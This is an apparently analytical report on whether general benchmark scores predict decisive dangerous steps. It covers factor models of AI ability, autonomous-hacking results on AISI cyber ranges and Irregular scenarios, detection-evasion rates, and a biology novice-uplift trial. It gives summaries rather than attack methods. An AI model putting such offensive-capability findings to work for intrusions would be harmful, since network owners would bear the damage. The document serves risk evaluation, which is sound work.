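A more reliable comparison adds a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions. The first component's share of the variation then falls from 92% to 77% between the first two periods, with seven systems in each. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising, for example by tuning systems for code. Ceiling effects may explain part of the fall, because average scores rose from 59% to 80%, and when scores cluster near the maximum, error makes up more of the remaining variation. No second component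 passed his significance test in any period, so the data don't establish a second shared ability.

Even the fall from 92% to 77% makes a system much more likely to score far above its general ability on a single test. If the first component explains 92% of the variation on an average test, the loading is about 0.96, and a system 2 standard deviations above the mean in general ability has a 0.007% chance of scoring more than 3 above the mean on that test. At 77%, the loading is 0.88 and the chance is 0.5%, about seventy times as high. For all 19 systems with complete results, Krakauer found that the share fell from 90% to the same 77% after removing the tendency of later systems to score higher.

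His claim that systems trade one skill against another is less secure. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, the residuals had an average correlation of −0.24, and he treats the negative values as evidence of trade-offs. But removing a component with nearly equal weights makes the five residuals add up to almost zero for every system. If they have equal variance, their average correlation has to be −0.25, whether or not any trade-off exists. The differences between pairs are more informative. The residuals for competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at 0.59, and those for school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, which suggests some narrower shared skills, though nineteen systems are too few to establish them firmly.

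### Several abilities instead of one

The obvious alternative to a single general score is to give each system several ability scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried this on 4,395 systems and 19 reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. In a standard factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share, and it rose with system size, measured by number of parameters. Kearns then converted the scores with a logistic curve that allows for guessing and let size influence the underlying abilities directly. After these changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%.

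Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. But a version with the logistic curve and no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of curve seems to explain most of the difference. All three factors also rise with size, so a system high on one will tend to be high on the others. Whether these systems appear to have one general ability or three related ones depends partly on how the analyst sets up the model.

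Kearns also ran a test similar to the company's problem. He hid one task at a time and estimated the systems' abilities from the other 18. He then estimated how the hidden task depends on those abilities, using the 80% of systems that scored lowest on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with his model, 1.47 with components and 3.56 with size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance.

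The averages hide some very bad predictions. For a task about reading a table of penguins, the error with Kearns's model was 0.08. For a logic puzzle called "Web of lies", it was 0.48 among the lower-scoring systems and 4.84 among the top fifth. An evaluator who had checked the model only on the weaker systems would have had no warning of the larger error. The puzzle was also the task that depended least on size, so a measure built on what large systems share was bound to predict it poorly. Thousands of systems had attempted these hidden tasks, but no such record exists for a decisive step.

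Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, kept the general factor and added a specific factor for each benchmark. In their model, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀g + a₁s − b)))

where g is the system's general ability, s is its specific skill on that benchmark, a₀ and a₁ are the item's discriminations for each, and b sets the difficulty. They fitted it to more than 4,000 systems on six benchmarks. When they paired a correct answer with a wrong one, their model gave the correct one the higher predicted chance about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a single general factor. The general factor therefore does most of the work, as its supporters would expect.

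However, ranking systems by general ability matched the leaderboard much less closely for the few strongest systems than across the whole ranking. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the systems on general ability alone, after allowing for things like who had submitted each one. About 90% of the systems in the top tenth stayed there, but of those in the top 1%, which would be about 40 systems, only one did. The researchers attribute this to noise in the leaderboard as well as specific skill.

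Their formula also adds the two abilities together, so enough general ability can make up for a missing specific skill. Suppose both discriminations are 1 and the difficulty, b, is 4. A system with a general ability of 6 and a specific skill of −2 has a 50% chance of passing the step, and so does a system with 2 for each. Suppose instead that the system must pass two parts, one depending on general ability and the other on specific skill, each with difficulty 2. Multiplying the two chances gives the uneven system 1.8% and the balanced one 25%. The product is the more natural choice for a step that someone can't avoid by talking or reasoning, but the sum may fit just as well for ordinary items that mix the two abilities.

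Measuring more abilities separately also requires more data. A Bayesian rebuild of Epoch's index uses four abilities, which cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-and-answer tests. Scores exist for only about 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and different runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities until its builders added assumptions, such as that newer releases in a model family usually improve. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) finds a finer set of stable skills and splits broad abilities such as language understanding into several parts.

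None of these models can detect an ability that its tests don't measure. A factor can be identified only from several tests that share it. If only one test draws on a skill, the model can't show whether that skill is useful elsewhere, and if no test does, the model omits the skill. When Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random, their more flexible models still fitted well, so an item's benchmark is only a partial guide to the skills it shares with other items. A test labelled "biology" may depend mainly on recall rather than on the skills needed for a laboratory step.

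### Deep and contingent explanations

Whether a general score predicts performance on an untested skill depends on why the general factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the system at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities that each take separate work to improve, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want systems that can do many things. Benchmark scores rise together in both worlds, so a factor analysis would find much the same general factor in either.

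If the deep explanation is right, a narrow skill that nobody trains for should improve along with everything else, and a general score is a fair guide to it. If the contingent explanation is right, the skill should stay roughly where it was while the general score rises, so the score will increasingly overestimate it. Overestimating a dangerous skill is safer than underestimating it. But the contingent explanation also implies that a developer who trains for the skill can improve it greatly while hardly changing the general score.

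Suppose a skill has a loading of 0.95 on the general factor among systems that weren't trained for it. One developer in 20 does train for it, which raises their system's score on the skill by 1.5 standard deviations. If a system is 2 standard deviations above the mean on the general factor, its chance of being more than 3 above the mean on the skill is 0.02% without the training and 90% with it. An evaluator who doesn't know whether the system had the training should put the chance at about 4.5%, roughly 200 times the estimate based on the loading alone. Asking about the training data could improve this estimate more than adding thousands of test items.

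Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training environments for particular industries, which would make less sense if models improved across the board without them. Epoch regards this as weak evidence, since such training might generalise well.

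A better test would use a benchmark that measures something unusual and check whether its scores follow the general factor. As Epoch AI acknowledges, outsiders don't know what the systems were trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Selection is also a problem, because benchmarks attract more attention when the best systems do badly on them. Developers could run this test for dangerous skills better than anyone else, because they know what they trained their systems on.

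The two worlds are extremes, and a general factor can arise without a single cause. Krakauer mentions Thomson's 1916 theory that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. If there were 100 independent abilities and each benchmark drew equally on a random 70 of them, two benchmarks would share 49 abilities on average and correlate at 49/70, or 0.7, close to Epoch's figure for benchmarks in different categories. An analyst would find a strong general factor, although the system has only separate abilities.

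A laboratory step that draws on just three of the 100 abilities would have a correlation of √(3/100), or about 0.17, with the total of all the abilities, compared with √(70/100), or 0.84, for each benchmark. A system two standard deviations above average overall would be expected to score only about a third of a standard deviation above average on the step. The correlation is low because the step draws on so few abilities, not because those three are unusual. Broad tests correlate because a system's strengths and weaknesses average out over 70 abilities, which doesn't happen over three. If AI systems are even partly like this, high correlations between broad benchmarks are weak evidence about any narrow step, and assuming that the step has the same loading as those benchmarks would be a serious mistake.

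### Cybersecurity as a test case

Cybersecurity is the best place to see these problems in practice, because evaluators have both a general score and many specialised tests. Epoch AI compares its general index to an IQ test and does not present it as a measure of specific skills. The index included almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so any prediction made from it about hacking relied on the general factor alone.

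For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates a system's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A system with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical system with a general score of 160. The general fit included too few cybersecurity benchmarks for this method to work, so Epoch added 34, refitted everything together and calculated a separate score, the Cyber-ECI.

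An early version, built from about fifteen benchmarks, appeared in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic system available only to selected partners, about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The gap between the two systems was visible on newer, harder benchmarks but barely showed on several older ones, where scores were close to the maximum.

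But the Cyber-ECI is an average over different skills. Most of its benchmarks measure exploit development, which means taking advantage of a known software flaw. An attack also requires vulnerability discovery, which means finding the flaw. Epoch AI found no public benchmark of discovery in source code on which the best models still had room to score higher. A more precise Cyber-ECI would therefore do little to narrow the estimate for a whole attack.

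Other evidence about the discovery of flaws is hard to interpret. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, and earlier systems might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that there was a clear jump in exploit development but no clear jump in discovery, a difference that a single cyber score can't show.

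The method also left out the kind of result that matters most for a decisive step. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview fully completed one simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other system failed all ten. Epoch AI couldn't include this result because its formula needs the average share of steps a system completes, which the institute hadn't published for Mythos Preview. The omission was reasonable for an index built from averages, but a company worried about complete attacks should give those three successes a lot of weight.

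Scaling also hides differences in how fast fields progress. Epoch AI sets each field's scale by giving two systems the same scores they have on the general index. If cyber skill had grown twice as much as general skill between those two systems, both scales would still show a rise of 20 points. Epoch warns against using the scores to compare long-term progress between fields. The scores would still show a sudden jump by one system, but they would not show a field steadily pulling ahead of the others, and a company with a fixed threshold needs to notice that change.

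The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The system uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its gains over that version came from later training. Its score on a broad exam with access to tools rose from 54.7% to 62.5%. *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the system, reports a much larger gain on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting real flaws, where the number of tasks completed within six hours rose from 39 to 130. Someone who saw only the exam scores would have had little reason to expect such a large change.

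Z.ai calls this cyber capability "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the system specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. Both accounts can be true. If the system mostly practised finding flaws but improved most at exploiting them, the training generalised within cybersecurity, which gives some support to the idea of a shared cyber ability. If the practice also covered exploitation, the gains fit the contingent explanation. It is unclear from the public descriptions which of these happened.

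Even within cybersecurity, the results were uneven. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it completed only 130 tasks on ExploitGym, while Fable 5 completed 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 293. According to Epoch AI, CyberGym gives the system a description of the flaw and asks for code that triggers a crash, although Z.ai describes it as a test of discovery. Epoch also suspects that the best systems are close to the highest achievable score. Similar CyberGym scores are therefore weak evidence that systems are equally good at finding flaws or at exploiting them.

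Evaluators disagree about whether open-weight systems, which anyone can download, are better or worse at hacking than their general scores suggest. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them trailed closed systems by an average of four months on the general index. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, they were six to seven months behind on the Cyber-ECI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was instead further behind in general ability than in cybersecurity. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matches the system's overall abilities to those of a closed system from December 2025, and its cyber abilities to those of one from February 2026. Differences in the dates, systems or tests could explain the disagreement. A company that used general scores to judge hacking ability would overestimate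 open-weight systems according to Epoch's tests, and underestimate GLM-5.2 according to CAISI's.

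## What tests of complete cyber and laboratory tasks show

Evaluators can check whether results on separate skills predict results on whole tasks by testing the same AI systems on both. They have made several such comparisons in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a large set of short hacking tasks, each testing one skill in a self-contained setting. It also tests systems on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a system has to take over by itself, step by step.

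### Average progress and complete runs

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the two best systems of April 2026, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview.

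| System | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |

An average of 16 steps out of 32 is not enough to determine how often a system completes the whole task. A system that always stops after step 16 never finishes, while one that finishes half its runs and fails at the first step in the rest has the same average and a 50% completion rate.

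To get a prediction from the average, an evaluator has to assume something about how difficulty is spread over the steps. The simplest assumption is that a system has the same chance p of getting past each one, counting any retries. Then

average steps = p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

and the chance of a complete run is p³². An average of 16 requires a p of about 95.3%, which gives a 22% chance of a complete run. An average of 22 requires about 97.6%, which gives 46%. The actual figures were 0 and 3 in 10. Neither is very surprising, since a system with a 22% chance would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. But both fall below the prediction, as they would if a few of the steps were much harder than the others.

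The average for Mythos Preview also combines three complete runs with seven failed ones. The complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the failed runs averaged about 18, only a couple more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the rise from 16 to 22 therefore came from the complete runs, and an evaluator who had seen only the failed runs would have had little sign that complete ones were possible.

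With ten attempts per system, all these rates are rough. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The later version's six complete runs, twice the earlier version's three, could be due to chance, because two systems with the same true rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

### The step that stopped the attack

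AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as having seven steps. One would expect the industrial part to be the decisive step, because it needs knowledge that few hackers have and few benchmarks test.

AISI found that the first version of Mythos Preview never finished the range because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. Its failures were therefore not evidence that it was weak on industrial equipment. The product rule for a pathway uses the chance of passing the industrial steps given that the model reaches them, and these runs did not measure that chance. If a company had built a special test of industrial skills, it would not have covered the steps where the model got stuck.

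The later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so it got past the industrial part at least three times. We don't know whether the first version could have got past that part too, but an evaluator could have found out by starting it after the IT sections.

### Equal scores on short tasks, unequal progress on the range

The cleanest way to check whether scores on short tasks predict performance on a cyber range is to compare how two systems with the same short-task scores do on one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* allows two such comparisons. AISI tested the systems on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task, and then ran them on a range called The Last Ones.

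| Open-weight system | Closed system with similar short-task scores | Progress on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Results on the short tasks correctly predicted the order of the two open-weight systems but overestimated how far both would get. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty on the short tasks, but on the range it kept pace with Opus 4.6 only as far as step 11 and then stalled.

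AISI can't tell from the runs why a system stalls. The system may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going. The difference matters for misuse because a person who knows how to do the missing step could get the system moving again, but a system that can't keep a long plan going would struggle on any long pathway. Starting GLM-5.2 afresh at step 12 would help to separate the two explanations. If it carried on without trouble, the length of the run was probably the problem.

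Either way, performance on the range depends on something the short tasks do not measure, which in a factor model would be a specific skill. The evidence is thin. AISI has few ranges, so it gives this comparison less weight than its short-task results, though it found broadly the same pattern on the other ranges. The two open-weight systems may also share a weakness from how their developers trained them, in which case short tasks might predict range performance better for closed systems.

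The short tasks gave almost no further information about the strongest systems. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process. Both systems still failed many of their runs on the range.

Near-perfect scores can hide differences that matter a great deal over a long sequence of steps. A system with a 96% chance of success at each of 32 independent steps completes them all 27% of the time, while a system with a 98% chance does so 52% of the time. An evaluator would need around 600 independent single-step trials to distinguish 98% from 96% reliably, many more than most benchmarks have at any one level of difficulty.

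### When the trend would have predicted a complete run

AISI also uses its short tasks to estimate time horizons like METR's, except that AISI reports the length of task a system completes 80% of the time. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. On this measure Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the best systems' horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024.

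The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, which is 75 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes, or a little over six doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, the trend would reach 20 hours in early 2028. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking system of its time, but even if the trend started from a horizon of one hour, it would not reach 20 hours until mid-2027. Mythos Preview completed the range in April 2026.

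This comparison is somewhat unfair to the trend. An 80% horizon of 20 hours is a stricter standard than three complete runs in ten, and AISI allowed 100 million tokens on the range, 40 times the limit on the short tasks. A forecaster who corrected for both would have predicted an earlier date, but would have had to guess the size of each correction because the short-task results don't show it.

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling every eight months. It had good reason to think its later, faster trend was solid, because leaving out any one system moved the doubling time only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both came out well above that trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a still faster one. Leaving out old systems one at a time tests whether the trend depends too heavily on any of them, but it doesn't test whether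 the next system will follow the trend.

### Single tasks and scenarios at Irregular

A second set of whole-task results comes from Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks. Its *CyScenarioBench* describes the company's benchmark of multi-stage attacks in simulated organisations. The researchers study a real incident, draw the attacker's options and their preconditions as a tree, and build a new environment around it. They keep the scenarios private so that systems can't have seen them in training. Some include simulated employees and monitoring tools that react to the attacker.

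Irregular built the benchmark because systems often do well at individual tasks but fail to combine them. For example, a system may lose track of what it has already changed or keep following a plan that can't work. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk, but the failures it describes should mean that they overestimate it, since a system that passes each task but can't connect them is less dangerous than its scores suggest.

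That may be changing. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* reports that systems can now chain single tasks into full operations, and mentions a group of AI agents that sustained an intrusion for several days. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI systems on single tasks (the first three rows of the table) and on complete scenarios.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
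| Attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

If every scenario needed one success at each of the three kinds of task, and these were independent, the product rule would predict a success rate of 41% for Sol and 52% for Astra, a rise of about a quarter. The actual rate more than doubled. The calculation is crude, because real scenarios need different mixtures of tasks and may need several of the same kind. But it shows that the single-task scores could reflect little of the improvement, because Sol was already close to the maximum on two of the three kinds.

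Scores on evading detection hardly moved, while results on complete scenarios changed much more. An evaluator who assumed evasion was the decisive step would not have predicted this. Either most of these scenarios need little evasion, or Astra found ways to complete them without it.

Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. If it never succeeded on the tenth, its average on the other nine was about 66%. Most of its failures were therefore in scenarios it could complete on another try, so its overall average of 59% understates what it can do for an attacker who is free to start again.

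Results on real software and hardware are less uniform. Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 challenges with no planted flaws, sorted by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Apart from the Elite group, the predicted difficulty levels were almost no help in predicting where Sol would succeed, and Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. From Sol to Astra, success rose more than fourfold on the Easy group but only twofold on the Medium group. Sol had succeeded about equally often on both groups, so evaluators could not have predicted this difference from its scores alone.

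The Elite challenges are the closest thing here to tail tasks, and neither system solved any of them, even though the total number of challenges solved rose from 34 to 86. As with the unsolved items discussed earlier, the results can't show whether Astra came close.

### Zero Energy

By autumn 2026 AISI had built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weak route planted for the system to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both systems succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical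 fault.

Eleven successes in a row mean that the true success rate is above about 76%, with 95% confidence. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so its best systems went from failing every run to passing every run within a few months. On CyScenarioBench, the same change of system raised the score from 27% to 59%.

The change is so sudden partly because the chances of success at each step multiply. A system with a 90% chance of success at each of 30 independent steps completes the whole sequence 4% of the time. At 95% per step, it does so 21% of the time, and at 99%, 74% of the time. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the whole task. This supports the view that ordinary scores can predict decisive steps, because anyone who knew the chance of success at each step precisely enough could, in principle, predict the jump.

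They can also point out that ordinary scores rose well before the first complete runs. No system could complete AISI's expert-level short tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 got further than Opus 4.5 had, and Mythos Preview finished the range two months after Opus 4.6 came out. These results gave people good reason to expect complete runs at some point, and the systems that completed a range were also among the best on short tasks.

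The scores were much worse at predicting when this would happen and how big the change would be. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the Astra systems solved it the first time AISI used it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as having expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Thesis9 adds that AISI had repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during the year. AISI didn't publish a prediction for Zero Energy from an item response model, so its surprise doesn't formally test one. But AISI has more data on AI hacking than almost anyone, so its surprise is a bad sign for a company with less data that hopes to rely on such a prediction.

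Results on short tasks suggested that the two open-weight systems would get further on The Last Ones than they did, and the trend in those results suggested that the best closed systems would finish it later than they did. Because the errors ran in both directions, a company can't correct for them by shifting every prediction the same way. Underestimating capability is the more dangerous error, and it occurred with the strongest systems.

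Two systems now complete Zero Energy every time, so the completion rate can't distinguish them, but time and cost still can. Constantin reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. Cost also matters for risk, because cheaper runs let an attacker make more attempts with the same money.

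### What the ranges leave out

None of these ranges had people defending the network. AISI notes that The Last Ones also lacked common defensive software and did not penalise systems for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team. A successful run therefore shows that a system can take over such a network when nobody is trying to stop it.

Detection may well be the decisive step on a defended network. Astra evaded detection in 52% of Irregular's single tasks. If an attack required one such success, the chance of completing it would fall by about half. If it required ten independent successes, the chance of achieving all ten would be about one in 700. The successes are unlikely to be independent, since a system that has found one way to stay hidden can probably use it again, so the true figure should lie between these two. That range is far too wide to base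 a decision on, and narrowing it would require tests that include defenders.

A misconfiguration also made Zero Energy easier. Thesis9 explains that the error gave the systems more access to internal machines than AISI had intended, though no login details, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The perfect scores therefore apply only to attacks that start from that foothold, and the chance of gaining one from outside has not been measured. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

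Other features made the test harder than it had to be, and possibly harder than real life. The systems had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, which gives an attacker less to search through but also fewer ways in. AISI had turned off the systems' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the systems can do rather than what the public can get from them. That is the right choice for judging whether a system needs stronger safeguards. AISI also regards the results as supporting OpenAI's rating of the systems. OpenAI defines its highest cybersecurity threshold partly by new, complete attacks on well-protected targets.

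Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is compatible with the Zero Energy finding, because "hardened" covers a wide range. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, while Irregular's hardest challenges use real products that neither OpenAI system could break. If a threshold refers to "hardened" targets without specifying which kind, whether a system meets it would depend on the target chosen.

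Whether a system fails on a range depends partly on its budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project between AISI and Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent systems can do. AISI says more time, more tokens or different prompts might also have changed the outcome when GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy. A psychometric ability estimate therefore applies to a system with a particular budget, and an attacker may have a larger one.

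### People with chatbots and agents on their own

Cyber ranges test an AI system alone. Trials with human participants can measure how much AI helps people, but their results can go out of date quickly. RAND, an American research organisation, gave novices and people with technical backgrounds eight hours to work on hacking challenges with help from the chatbots available in August 2025. Almost nobody solved the harder challenges, and the benefit from AI was not statistically significant.

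In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands on a computer by itself. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 systems of early 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers wrote simple prompts with no real hacking knowledge and stepped in mainly when a process froze.

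In at least one case, an AI system used progress that a different system had left on the target, so some of the times and costs may be too low. This is unlikely to explain the whole change, because the systems had improved and the agent had also taken over the work that the human participants had been unable to do. The first trial was a reasonable measure of what people could do with a chatbot, but it didn't show the most they could do a few months later by handing the job to an agent.

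### Novices in the laboratory

Laboratory work is harder to hand over to AI, because somebody has to do the physical steps. The trial of 153 novices described earlier, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps people do those steps. Four of the 77 people with access to AI completed the whole workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%), a difference well within chance.

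The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, which just missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also probably got further through the intermediate steps of each task. As on The Last Ones before April 2026, there was more evidence of partial progress than of complete success.

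The cell-growing task was not the main barrier. More than half of the participants without AI managed it, but at most about one in eight of those who did also completed all the other tasks. With AI, that proportion was at most about one in thirteen. AI help with growing cells therefore could not raise the completion rate much unless AI also helped with the harder tasks.

Written tests give a very different impression of the same period. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) asked about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. Access to AI also greatly raised novices' scores on practical virology in the computer-based study described earlier. An evaluator who treated such scores as measures of laboratory ability would have expected AI to make a large difference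 in the trial.

Written and hands-on results differ because a written question states the problem and supplies the relevant details. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter, describe them to the AI system and then carry out its advice by hand. The written score measures only the quality of the advice. By the product rule, excellent advice adds little if the novice usually fails at one of the other parts. A written test can still show whether a system has the knowledge to help with a step, and a system that gives wrong answers is unlikely to be much help.

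However, the trial is weak evidence of safety. So few people completed the workflow that the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13% with AI and from 2% to 15% without it, which is compatible with AI doubling the rate or halving it. The participants were novices working alone, so the result may not carry over to trained biologists or to teams. They also used AI systems from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

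Given RAND's experience with hacking, the result may no longer hold. A better system might ask the novice for missing details or spot a mistake in a photograph, which would help with the parts that written tests leave out. The novice would still have to do the physical work, so an abrupt change like the one RAND saw in hacking is less likely in a laboratory. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as in 2025, each with up to eight weeks in a laboratory.

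## Predicting hard tasks from what they demand

An item response model estimates a task's difficulty from the results of systems that have tried it, so it can't give a reliable value to a task that every system has failed. But people can often tell that a task is hard before anyone attempts it. A teacher who adds a second unknown to an algebra problem knows that more pupils will get it wrong. If evaluators could judge AI tasks by what the tasks demand, they could place a decisive step on the difficulty scale without waiting for a system to complete it. This approach is the best reply to the worry about missing hard items. METR uses a simple version of it, with human completion time as the only feature of each task.

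Psychometricians have had a formal version since 1973, the linear logistic test model. It keeps the item response curve but builds each item's difficulty out of the item's features:

b = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Each d is the level of one demand, such as reasoning, and each w is the amount that one level of that demand adds to the difficulty. Suppose results on ordinary items give a weight of 0.8 for reasoning and 0.4 for specialist knowledge. A new task at level 5 on both has a difficulty of 6, and a system of ability 4 has a 12% chance of solving it (every item in the model has a discrimination of 1). Nobody needs to have attempted the task, but the list of demands has to be complete and the weights have to stay the same at levels above those of the ordinary items. If the fourth and fifth levels of reasoning each add 1.6 instead of 0.8, the difficulty is 7.6 and the chance drops to 3%.

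### Eighteen scales of demand

The most thorough attempt at such a list is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). A journal version appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The paper provides 18 rubrics for rating a task's demands. Eleven cover cognitive skills such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences, and two cover how unusual the task is and how long it takes. Ratings go from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), and each level has three example tasks. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

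For instance, a puzzle about where Sally will look for her marble, which Anne moved while Sally wasn't looking, could rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, each extra level means about a tenth as many people could solve the task, so roughly one person in 10,000 could solve a task at level 5.

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, where a "task" is a group of similar items. This produced almost 290,000 ratings. Five of the researchers also rated a sample by hand, and GPT-4o's ratings were close to the ones they settled on (agreement averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good).

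They then ran 15 AI systems on all the items and gave each system an ability profile with one number per demand. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, they kept only items on which no other demand had a higher rating, plotted the success rate at each level and fitted a logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight system, had an ability of 4.3 and solved 62% of these items. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 items would lower that share to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

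Comparing a system's ability profile with a task's demand profile can also explain why the system fails. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales attempting a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its second ability is below the required 4, however strong its third ability is.

### How well the predictions carry over

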